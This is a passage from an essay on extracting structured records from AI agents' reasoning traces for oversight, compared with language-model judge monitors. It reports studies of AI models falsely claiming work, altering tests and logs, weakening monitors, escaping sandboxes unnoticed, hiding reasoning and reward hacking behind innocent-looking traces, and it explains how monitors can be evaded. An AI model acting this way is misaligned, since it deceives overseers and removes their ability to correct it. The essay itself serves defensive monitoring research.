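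False claims about work are a known problem in ordinary use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), an OpenAI study, describes a conversation in which ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times. After the user had waited for hours, ChatGPT admitted that it could not do the work. The judge monitor that found this case inferred the falsehood from contradictions between ChatGPT's statements. Checking a log would have exposed the falsehood sooner, because the log would have contained no record of background work.

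Actions that a model takes but doesn't mention in its trace matter most for oversight, because no search of the extracted records can find them. Even a perfect extractor can't recover an intention that the trace leaves out. A reviewer could find an edit to a test in the log, but couldn't tell from the log alone that the model never mentioned it. Reviewers need to know that to distinguish an agent that explains an unusual step from one that hides it.

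Most acts that agents don't mention will be innocent, however, and many that seem unmentioned will be ones whose mention the extractor missed. Suppose a log contains 1,000 edits to tests, of which agents mention 950 in their traces, and the extractor records 55% of those mentions. About 478 edits will then have no matching record, although agents failed to mention only 50. The log still shows where to look, so a person or a language model can read only the part of the trace around each edit.

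An overseer can also compare the trace with what the model tells other people. This can reveal a mismatch that the final report alone would not show. In a test that AISI reported in April 2026, models received a history in which they had already reasoned about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as benign. For two older Claude models, the figure was 5% to 8%. AISI did not know the cause, and all the models could tell its scenarios from real use when asked, so the rates in real use may differ.

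Elkoussy and Perez used software to collect every file path, identifier and number in an agent's final answer and check whether each had appeared in a tool's output. The agent had to answer questions about where to find functions and classes in 16 Python projects. With an ordinary prompt, the largest model they tested, Qwen3.5-397B, answered half the questions correctly, but none of its answers passed the check, apparently because it had answered from memory.

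When a stricter prompt required the models to answer only from evidence or refuse, more answers passed, but mostly because more of them were refusals. Refusals contain no names to check, so they pass automatically. Rules over extracted records have the same weakness. An agent whose trace yields no records passes every rule that only forbids things, whether it behaved well or wrote nothing down.

A language model that judged the same answers agreed with the check 77.6% of the time, but the two would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance because both rejected most answers. The judge approved 6.4% of them, and the check approved 20.9%.

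### Searching and counting across many traces

A search can also fail because it leaves out relevant traces. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a fourth incident was in a set of transcripts the scan missed, from other tests with internet access.

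The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. In the second, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first stage is close to entity extraction in its simplest form, and it meant Claude didn't have to read the other 98%. The search could still have missed an intrusion that left no such sign in the text.

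Other tools look for patterns that nobody has specified. Anthropic's Clio, from 2024, uses a language model to record a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, then groups similar conversations and describes each group. Docent, which the research laboratory Transluce released in 2025, lets people search a collection of agent transcripts in plain language and groups the behaviours it finds. Both resemble extraction with an open schema, because the categories come from the material.

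Sheahan's study at OpenAI drew on users' reactions to find failures that the company hadn't thought to test for. Language models searched ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming frustrated or upset, then checked whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it. They described what went wrong, quoted evidence and grouped the cases by theme. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for its models in conversations where the user's mood worsened.

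The results matched known differences between ChatGPT's models, such as complaints that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. On a separate test set with human labels, newer judges had higher F1 scores than older ones and gave more accurate severity ratings. But the method depends on users' reactions, so it would probably miss flattery that users enjoy, and it has little evidence to use when a coding agent works alone overnight. It was also applied to conversations, so the results don't show how well the same approach would work on reasoning traces.

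All of these tools produce counts, which are hard to interpret without knowing the rule for what was counted. In December 2026, AISI reported that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, gives neither the number of runs nor the definition of "considered". One natural reading is that a run counted if the thought came up at least once.

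If so, the figure depends heavily on the length of the traces. Suppose each step has an independent 1.6% chance of mentioning a possible test. A trace of 20 steps would then have a 28% chance of containing at least one mention, and a trace of 200 steps would have a 96% chance, even though the rate per step is the same. The share of steps that mention a test would be a fairer way to compare models whose traces differ in length.

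Anthropic's figure for the same model is 43%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026), helps to show that the two numbers are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's investigators used readouts of the model's internal state as well as the transcripts, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. Only scores of 6 or more counted, and a score that high required the readouts to connect the model's belief to a concrete choice. The two figures also come from different scenarios.

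An overseer could use the records to count how many traces contain a "belief about being tested" and how many of the same traces explicitly link that belief to a later decision. The second count would probably be less reliable, since extractors are less accurate on relations than on entities. It would also miss any belief that the model didn't write down, though Anthropic's readouts might detect some of these.

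### What makes a record auditable

An outsider who doubts a count can trace each record back to the text by its source span and position. Each record should also name the version of the prompt, along with those of the extractor and schema. Otherwise, an overseer who sees "alteration of a check" become more common in March can't tell whether the agents' behavior changed or someone widened the definition.

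The outsider should also be able to run the extraction again. Berdoz and colleagues found with their puzzle traces that a second run won't always give the same records, so the overseer should publish how much repeated runs differ and keep the original output alongside any new one. Companies retire their models, so a rerun may be impossible a year later unless the overseer has its own copy of the extractor's weights.

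Protection from alteration matters because the people and systems under scrutiny may have a reason to change the record. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter the logs of their own runs, although METR found no evidence that any had succeeded in altering the reasoning text. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that is different, for practical purposes, for every text. For record *r*ₙ, the software computes

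*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ),

so each fingerprint depends on all the records before it. If someone edits record 500, every fingerprint from the 500th onwards changes. An outside party that holds a copy of the latest fingerprint will notice the difference. Without that outside copy, the editor could simply recompute the whole chain. And the method can't show that a record was accurate when it went in, or that nobody left one out.

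The overseer has to keep the original trace, because the extracted records contain only what the schema covers. Anthropic found its fourth incident, from January, in transcripts it still had in August. If it had kept only the output of its first scan, it would have missed the incident.

Outside auditors often can't get the original trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic can return a model's raw reasoning to customers, while OpenAI provides only summaries. Google displays the reasoning in one of its consoles, but its API returns only a cryptographically signed token. If an extractor reads a summary, the source spans in its records point to that summary, so an auditor who checks them can't see what the summary left out.

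*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that developers should give third parties access to traces and publish measures of how well monitoring works. Its review of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of the three had disclosed every measure, though each measure had been reported by at least one of them. The paper recommends repeating the review with either evaluators inside the companies or an independent verification body.

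### Logging laws and privacy

Records also matter for legal reasons. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and it points to a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026 for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

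The duty applies only to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, so an agent that repairs a billing program would usually fall outside it. The Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but it doesn't specifically mention reasoning traces, so a company could plausibly comply by keeping only an action log. Extracted records might help the company search its logs, but they would be a poor substitute for the logs because an extractor can be wrong about what happened.

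Keeping reasoning traces can conflict with privacy law. European data protection rules require organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A reasoning trace can contain a customer's medical history, a company's source code or a password that the agent found in a configuration file. Extraction makes this material easier to misuse, because a thief could query the database for every credential instead of searching millions of pages.

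Overseers can reduce the danger by storing a keyed fingerprint of each password instead of the password. Anyone with the key can still find every trace containing the same password. Overseers can also store traces separately from records and log everyone who opens them. If the hash chain covers fingerprints of the traces rather than their text, a company can delete a user's data without breaking the chain. However, it must also delete the source spans from records that quoted the deleted text, and nobody can check those records afterward.

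Restrictions on access also affect the counts. Sheahan's study used only conversations from users whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may use ChatGPT for different and more sensitive things, so they could encounter different failures.

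## Extraction compared with a language model as judge

AI developers already run judge monitors on a large scale, so extraction is worth adding only if it does something a judge doesn't, or does the same job more accurately or for less money. Nobody seems to have tested the two methods on the same traces, so any comparison has to rely on tests of judges, tests of extractors on other kinds of text, and reasoning about how each method works.

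### OpenAI's layers of monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI described its internal monitoring as four layers, after which people decide how to respond. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it writes and escalate anything that looks concerning. Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, which is a judge monitor. Layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is automated investigation.

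The order probably reflects how much compute each method needs. A probe adds little to what the model already uses, so it can cover everything, while an agent that searches through files and logs needs too much for most runs. But misses add up in any such arrangement. If each of three layers examines only what the previous one escalated, and each passes on 90% of the real cases it receives, people will see only 73% of the real cases.

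A monitor also has to rank what it finds. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, explains that OpenAI's highest severity level, P0, is the only one that immediately pages its security team. Two cases in which agents had weakened the company's monitoring received lower ratings, and the system didn't automatically stop either run. Extracted records could support a simpler rule, such as paging someone about every completed change to a monitor, even if a judge rates the change harmless. People would tolerate this only if the extractor had a very low false positive rate.

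OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to get past the monitors. The recorded incidents and simulated attacks cover only misconduct that somebody has noticed or imagined. An audit of real traffic can find other misconduct, but it needs a large sample to find anything rare.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said that an earlier version of the monitor had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. But OpenAI also said it couldn't yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor missed in open-ended real traffic. An extractor would face the same problem, because an empty result doesn't show that no misbehaviour occurred.

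### How *Monitoring Monitorability* scores monitors

Researchers need to know the right answers in advance to measure how many cases a monitor misses. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI study that found traces more revealing than actions alone, gets these answers from three kinds of test.

- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the model's input and see whether its behaviour changes. For example, they give a model a cybersecurity question, and in some runs they add that the model won't be deployed if it turns out to have advanced knowledge of the subject. If it then gets more questions wrong, the added text is the cause, and the monitor should find signs of this in the trace. In one trace the model wrote, "So choose C to be wrong."
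- A process test uses problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a small number of theorems. If the model gets the right answer, it must have followed one of the known routes, and the monitor has to find evidence of it.
- An outcome-property test uses tasks where the result itself reveals what happened. If a coding task is impossible and the unit tests pass anyway, the model must have subverted them.

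In the intervention tests, the researchers tell the monitor that the model received the added text even when it didn't. The monitor's instructions are then the same for both groups, so it can't use them to tell which group a response came from. But a single wrong answer from the model remains ambiguous, because a model that received the added warning may simply not have known the right answer.

All three kinds of test could be used on an extractor. Process tests would probably suit it best, since a step such as "applies the Chinese remainder theorem" is easy to turn into a record. Outcome-property tests would mostly require it to record events, such as a change to a check. Intervention tests would be harder, because the extractor would have to record a relation between the added text and the model's decision, and extractors do worse on relations than on entities.

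The study's metric is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

The true positive rate (TPR) is recall. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless traces that the monitor does not flag, or 1 minus the false positive rate. A monitor that flips a coin for each trace has a TPR × TNR score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

The researchers chose g-mean² because F1 depends on how common the behaviour is, which differs from model to model. If 90 of 100 traces contain cheating, a useless monitor that flags all 100 has 90% precision and 100% recall. Its F1 is about 0.95, but its g-mean² is 0 because it flags every harmless trace. An excellent monitor with a TPR and TNR of 0.99 has an F1 of 0.99 if half the traces contain cheating, but only about 0.66 if 1% do. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

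This makes g-mean² suitable for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to an overseer's workload. In the invented figures from earlier examples, a judge has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 4.2%, while a search of extracted records has a recall of 55% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The judge scores 0.77 and the search 0.55. But in a million traces that are nearly all harmless, the judge would raise about 42,000 false alarms and the search about 1,000. An overseer who can review only 2,000 traces might reasonably prefer the search.

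### What the scores show

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the study for a wider audience. The suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, covering sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), bias and misconduct as well as ordinary reasoning. The monitor was usually GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort. Monitors given both the trace and the actions generally did best.

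Most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, but results varied between tests. Scores were very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about sycophancy. Short traces were also hard to monitor, and they would be hard for an extractor too because they contain less text to turn into records.

The score depends on both the monitor and the model. More capable monitors did better, and so did monitors that spent longer reasoning. Extra reasoning raised the score more when the monitor had the trace than when it had only the actions.

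One finding suggests a way to get more material for either method. A smaller model that reasons for longer can do about as well on a task as a larger model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. However, the smaller model needs more computing power, and the match in ability isn't always exact. The researchers call this the "monitorability tax".

The other way is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and give the monitor the new reasoning trace as well. This helped most when the original reasoning was brief. The model's answers to these questions helped less than the reasoning behind them, so an extractor should process the follow-up trace too. The researchers tried only a few questions and describe the results as preliminary.

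The study also found that two large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, hadn't made traces much harder to monitor. But OpenAI's more recent system card for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, says that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying that this holds "across most output token lengths", even for monitors with the full context. Shorter traces therefore can't explain the whole decline. A good result for either judges or extractors on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

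### Misconduct that nobody listed

A judge has a clear advantage when overseers don't know what they are looking for. They can prompt it to flag anything that looks dishonest, and it can use what it learned in training about cheating in general. Sheahan's search of ChatGPT conversations found failures this way, and the monitor OpenAI described in March 2026 also found cases that would probably have gone unnoticed. Neither result shows how many other unfamiliar cases the judges missed.

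If a behavior fits none of the specific categories in a closed schema, an extractor can only store it under "other", and may not store it at all. Suppose an agent avoids a failing test by changing the computer's clock. A language model acting as judge might flag the trace as odd. An extractor set up to record changes to tests, graders, monitors and logs would probably leave it out, because a clock is none of these.

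A language model judge is better suited to discovering a new trick, but once someone has discovered it, extraction has the advantage because an overseer can search stored records for it. This works only if the schema was broad enough from the start. A schema broad enough to catch changes to clocks, for example, will also produce many more records of ordinary work.

### False alarms and missing context

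When misconduct is rare, small error rates produce large numbers of false alarms under either method, as the earlier calculations showed. But the two methods make different mistakes. A judge may raise its score because a trace discusses cheating at length, even if the agent decides against it, while an extractor may record the same discussion as a plan to cheat. A judge can also use the rest of the trace to work out whether the user allowed an action. A search of extracted records can do this only if the extractor recorded the permission.

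An extractor also has more chances than a judge to make an error, since any of a trace's hundreds of steps can produce a false record. A narrower query removes many of these errors but also misses some real cases. A judge's prompt can set the same conditions as the query, but the developer can't easily tell whether the judge applied them to every trace. Software that queries the records applies the conditions the same way each time.

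### Repeatability and evidence

A judge may give the same trace 58 out of 100 on one run and 63 on the next. If the threshold is 60, the software flags the trace only the second time. Repeated extraction varies too, as Berdoz and colleagues found with their logic puzzles. But an overseer can extract the records once, keep them and ask any number of questions, and each question will get the same answer every time. The overseer can also keep a judge's scores, but they answer only one question.

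This helps anyone who has to defend a published count, but it can also make the count look more reliable than it is. Even an exact query searches records that are only one sample of what the extractor might have produced.

Records can also help people who have to check a long trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports a study in which people looked for errors in models' reasoning. Many found the traces too long, repetitive and badly organised to follow. Several couldn't connect conclusions to their premises when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some started with the initial plan, others with key assumptions or results, and others by looking for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling.

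A table of records with source spans would serve all three groups better than a score, because each could go straight to the part it wanted. It would be less help to those who couldn't follow the links between steps, because automatic extraction is weakest at finding links. A judge that has to quote its evidence will still quote what supports its verdict, while an extractor should record every event that fits the schema, including those that count in the agent's favour.

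Specific findings may also be more useful than a general verdict for correcting a model. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) labels the role of each reasoning step and looks for patterns in the sequence. In that study, asking a model to try again reproduced the same kind of failure, while an instruction aimed at the procedure missing from its reasoning changed how it reasoned. The study concerned failures of reasoning rather than misconduct, but an engineer correcting an agent's misconduct also needs to know what went wrong.

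### Persuasive text

A reasoning trace is also an argument for what the model did. The billing agent writes "Maybe the test is just wrong" before changing the test, and a judge that reads the whole trace may be convinced. METR's investigators saw something similar when one of their AI reviewers kept adopting the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. A model that has convinced itself a decision is right will usually leave a plausible case for it in the trace, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

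An agent has less room to mislead an extractor than a judge, at least in principle. Suppose an agent writes, "The user approved this change last week." A judge might accept the claim and lower its suspicion score. An extractor only has to record that the agent made the claim, and an overseer can then look for the approval in the message log. The extractor also answers narrower questions, such as whether a step mentions a change to a test, which are harder to argue about than whether the agent behaved well.

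An extractor built on a language model reads the same words as a judge, so persuasive wording may mislead it too. If an agent keeps describing its edit as "cleanup", the extractor may file it as routine work or leave it out. If the trace contains text addressed to its reader, such as an instruction to ignore the next paragraph, the extractor might follow it. Persuasion doesn't affect a fixed text pattern, but an agent can avoid a match by using different words. Researchers would have to run both extractors and judges on persuasive traces to find out how much protection extraction gives.

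Extraction replaces one large judgment with many small ones, which are easier to inspect, but a language model still makes them. The extractor therefore shares many of a judge's weaknesses. It can misread negation, lose track of a reference in a long text or change its behaviour when someone rewords the prompt or updates the model. *The Tell-Tale Trace* acknowledges that the labeller's errors carry over into everything calculated from its labelled steps, and that measuring agreement between labellers limits this problem without removing it. Extraction errors carry over into the results of a database query in the same way.

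### Tests of simple text methods, probes and judges

Two sets of tests from 2026 compare judges with methods that don't read a trace in the ordinary sense. Both use tasks that are hard for judges, because ordinary benchmarks have become too easy. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, has five tasks:

- predicting when the model will stop reasoning
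- detecting self-destructive behaviour
- estimating how uncertain the model's answer would be if it had to give one immediately
- identifying sycophancy
- flagging answers that are unusual for the model

Methods trained on data from a particular task could do well on that task, while standard language-model monitors and other ready-made methods generalised poorly. Trained extractors have a similar advantage over prompted models, but they also need labelled examples, which are scarce for rare misconduct.

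A later paper from ICML, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, presents nine tasks in which the trace leaves out or misrepresents what drove the model's behaviour. Each task has one test set that resembles the training data and one that differs from it. The researchers give more weight to the second, because a method can do well on familiar data by learning an accidental feature of the dataset, such as a word that appears mostly in one group of traces.

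They compared four kinds of method:

| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Probe | The model's internal activations |
| Term frequency | How often each word appears in the trace |
| Language-model monitor | The text of the trace, with an optimised prompt |
| Language-model agent | The trace, along with tools for examining the model's internals |

The tasks were so difficult that both the language-model monitors and human reviewers often did no better than chance. No method was best overall. Narrow classifiers, the monitors and the agent each did best on some tasks. The researchers also combined all the methods, choosing the combination on the familiar test sets and scoring it on the unfamiliar ones. This ensemble beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

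The people the ensemble beat were often guessing, so that is a low bar, and the researchers present the ensemble only as a baseline for others to improve on. The more useful result for oversight is that different methods succeed on different tasks. A trace may still contain a usable signal when a judge fails on it, because the signal may be in the wording or the activations rather than in what the model openly states.

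Counting terms captures less than full extraction, though. A term-frequency method counts the words in a trace, multiplies each count by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. It ignores word order, so it gives the same score to "I changed the test and left the code alone" and "I changed the code and left the test alone". An extractor would record the test as the thing changed in the first sentence and the code in the second.

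Either method could do better. Word counts may pick up a stylistic habit that no schema has a field for, while records can capture who did what and whether they did it. The ICML results are therefore a reason to test extraction alongside judges, but they don't show how well extraction would do. CoT2Graph failed to recognise most hallucinated steps, which suggests that adding structure doesn't guarantee a better result.

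### What extraction costs

Suppose a trace has 15,000 tokens and 456 steps, more than twice the average number in ReasoningFlow's collection. A judge that reads it once takes in 15,000 tokens, plus its instructions. A thorough extractor might make one call to a language model for each step and include everything written up to that point, so that it can work out what "it" or "that file" refers to. Each call then reads half the trace on average, or 7,500 tokens. The total is

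456 × 7,500 = 3,420,000 tokens,

or 228 times as much as the judge reads. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading a million such traces would cost $15,000 with the judge and $3.42 million with the extractor. The gap also grows with length. A trace twice as long has about twice as many steps, and each call reads twice as much text, so the extractor's cost roughly quadruples while the judge's only doubles.

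Caching removes most of this cost. When several calls begin with the same text, the software can reuse the model's earlier work on that text, and companies that sell access to models often charge much less for the repeated part. Each token of the trace is new only once across the 456 calls, so if repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, 15,000 tokens cost the full price and the other 3,405,000 cost a tenth. The total equals the price of 355,500 tokens at the full rate. Caching works only if the prompt puts the fixed instructions and the trace first and the question about the current step last.

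A partial schema reduces the cost further. If the overseer cares only about changes to tests and logs, a simple text filter can pick out the steps that might mention one. The extractor then makes fewer calls, though it will miss any step that the filter misses. A small extractor can also replace the large model. The table shows what these savings might do if the filter keeps one step in ten and the small model costs a twentieth as much per token:

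| Method | Cost of input, in full-price tokens | Compared with one judge reading |
|---|---|---|
| One reading by a judge | 15,000 | 1 |
| One call per step | 3,420,000 | 228 times |
| One call per step, with caching | 355,500 | 24 times |
| Caching, one step in ten | About 48,000 | 3 times |
| Caching, every step, small model | About 17,800 | 1.2 times |

An extractor can also read the whole trace once and write all the records together. Its input then costs the same as the judge's, but it writes much more. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, 100 records of 80 tokens each cost as much as 40,000 input tokens. The 15,000 tokens of input bring the total to 55,000, compared with 17,500 for a judge that writes a 500-token verdict. Extraction becomes cheaper from the fourth question onwards if the judge has to reread the trace for each question and the records can answer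 them all. The saving could disappear if a single pass misses many more events than separate calls would.

Judges can also be made cheaper by training smaller models. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* describes a monitor trained from Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that is small by current standards. It detected scheming (covertly pursuing aims that the developer or user doesn't share) better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small commercial models did with ordinary prompts. An overseer should therefore compare a small extractor with a small judge as well as with an expensive one.

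OpenAI already runs misalignment monitoring on all external uses of Astra that involve tools, despite a computing cost it describes as significant. Full extraction, at 24 times the cost of a judge, would still be hard to justify for every trace, but it could be affordable for traces that a judge flags and a random sample of the rest.

### Using the two together

The simplest way to combine a judge and an extractor is to run them separately and investigate anything either one flags. If the judge catches 80% of cases and the extractor 55%, and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.20 × 0.45, or 91%. If the extractor finds only cases that the judge also catches, the total stays at 80%. Investigators also have to check the false alarms from both, so this approach makes most sense where missing a case would do serious harm.

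Another option is to use extraction to find the evidence and a judge to interpret it. Researchers have found that a monitor can detect more by first extracting quotations and then judging only those than by reading the trace once, though the gain varies by setting. The second stage has far less text to read, which probably makes a brief admission harder to overlook. The risk is that the first stage omits evidence the judge needs.

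For that reason, the first stage should pass on every relevant passage, even when the extracted record is incomplete. In the earlier example, the extractor found 85% of events but got every part of the record right for only 55%. If a judge then recognises 90% of the cases that reach it, passing on every relevant passage would give a recall of about 77%, compared with about 50% if complete records were required. The judge also needs some of the surrounding text. For example, "I updated that file so it expects 20.00" looks harmless without the user's instruction not to touch the tests.

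A developer with a limited budget could run a judge on every trace and store simple entities from each one, such as file names, commands and web addresses. It could then extract full records only from the traces the judge flags and from a random sample of the others. The sample would show what the judge tends to miss, and the entities would let the developer search old traces when someone discovers a new trick.

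Reviewers still need the original trace when someone disputes a result. Suppose the extractor records that the billing agent changed a test, and the judge concludes that the agent broke the user's rule. The agent's developer might reply that the user later withdrew the rule. If the extractor missed the withdrawal, the reviewer can't settle the dispute from the records or the verdict and has to check the user's messages in the trace.

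## What extraction misses when reasoning is left out or disguised

Rereading the original trace won't reveal what the agent did if the agent never wrote it down. Suppose the billing agent had changed the test but written only that the rounding looked right and that it would tell the user the bug was fixed. An extractor would accurately record one claim about work done. A search for altered checks would find nothing, just as it would if the agent had actually fixed the rounding.

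A judge monitor reads the same trace and can miss the same act, but sometimes one method catches an act that the other misses. Which method is affected more depends on how the trace came to look clean.

### Reasoning that a model never writes down

A model can do part of its reasoning in its internal activations. A judge and an extractor both miss that part, because it leaves no text for them to read. In pre-release tests, AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any working, and rated the problems by how long a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

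Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range of tasks, with 43 benchmarks. It measures how long people typically take on tasks that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. For models such as GPT-5.5, this was roughly three minutes, and it had doubled about every year since 2019. At that pace, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take about 2.7 years. AISI saw a much larger jump from earlier models to Astra than yearly doubling would suggest, though the two tests aren't directly comparable and competition mathematics may suit unwritten calculation unusually well.

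When the trace leaves out the relevant reasoning, an overseer has to rely on the agent's actions, which are also getting harder to monitor. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. The monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identified only as DERWENT.

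AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs.

### Leaving out one subject

A model can also write a long, ordinary-looking trace that omits one step. A judge has a slight advantage here because it can notice the gap. If an agent notes a failing test and then reports success without describing a repair, a careful reader will notice that the repair is missing. A fixed schema has no type for a missing step. An overseer could search for claims of success with no repair before them, but the schema would have to cover ordinary repairs, and the search would also return every honest trace in which the extractor had missed the repair.

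AISI explicitly instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up in traces of tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models omit content in ordinary use, without such instructions.

OpenAI had tested a similar ability in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026). Each of the more than 13,000 tasks combined a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the trace, such as to avoid certain keywords, write only in lowercase or add a given word to every sentence. A model's score was the share of its traces that followed the instruction.

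The 13 reasoning models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but models that reasoned for longer did worse. One small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. Software that searched for more effective prompts also raised scores, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

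OpenAI concluded that models' ability to control their reasoning traces was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at the time. This result is less reassuring for extraction because many of the instructions have nothing to do with hiding information. For example, a trace written in lowercase yields the same records as any other. The instruction to avoid keywords matters most for extraction, and OpenAI acknowledges that models control some features of their traces better than others.

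The range of scores also depends on which models the researchers tested. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning trace than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because OpenAI's test didn't exist yet.

### Unfamiliar words and innocent explanations

A change of vocabulary causes more problems for an extractor with a fixed schema than for a judge. If the billing agent described its edit as "realigning the reference value", the sentence might not match any definition in the extractor's prompt, but a judge could work out from the surrounding text what the agent was doing.

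Reasoning can also become harder to extract gradually, as a model slips into shorthand. Rewarding correct answers gives a model little reason to write clearly for people, so its traces can drift towards abbreviations and private terms. Some of GPT-5's traces contain illegible passages. Redwood Research suggests that models that do much of their reasoning without text might drift further from human patterns of thought, because human writing would no longer constrain that reasoning.

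Judges and extractors both become less accurate as a trace gets harder to read, but an extractor's failure is easier to overlook. A judge can report that it couldn't follow the trace, while an extractor returns fewer records, which looks the same as good behaviour. To detect this, overseers could add an "unreadable" record type or track the share of steps that yield any record. If that share drops from 30% to 10% with a new model, a fall in recorded misconduct is weak evidence that the model behaves better.

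An agent's innocent explanation for changing a test is more likely to mislead a judge than an extractor, which only has to record the change. The extractor loses this advantage if the trace describes only honest work while the model does something else.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes how reasoning traces can become misleading even when no one punishes a model for what it admits. The researchers trained open models on tasks that allowed cheating, and the models consistently learned to cheat. Some runs included a KL penalty, a common addition to training that discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. The paper reports that in those runs the models cheated while their traces described actually solving the problem.

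One plausible explanation is that the penalty discouraged changes to a long passage of reasoning more than changes to a short answer. Without the penalty, however, the models showed more emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that spreads from cheating to unrelated situations.

An overseer can still catch a model that omits or disguises its reasoning if the model's actions look wrong. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to bad behavior.

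### Google's accidental penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that the run was small and not part of any production model.

During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in its traces fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. After Google removed the penalty's access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run, according to the passage Cheng quotes. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though two runs are limited evidence.

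These percentages show what an extractor would have reported. Suppose the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in hacks. For every 1,000 hacks at the start, the figures would then be:

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 | Up 26% |
| Mentioned in the trace | 888 | 801 | Down 10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | About four times as many |

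Even a perfect extractor would have shown hacking falling by 10% when it actually rose by a quarter. A search for hacking-related words would have shown a 61% fall. This suggests that the model still revealed many of its hacks but used fewer of the obvious words, so a text pattern or a narrow schema would miss more of them than a good judge would.

The usual way to correct a count is to have reviewers read a random sample of traces. They can find mentions that the extractor missed, but they would have had to inspect the code to find the 459 unmentioned hacks.

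### Keeping records out of training

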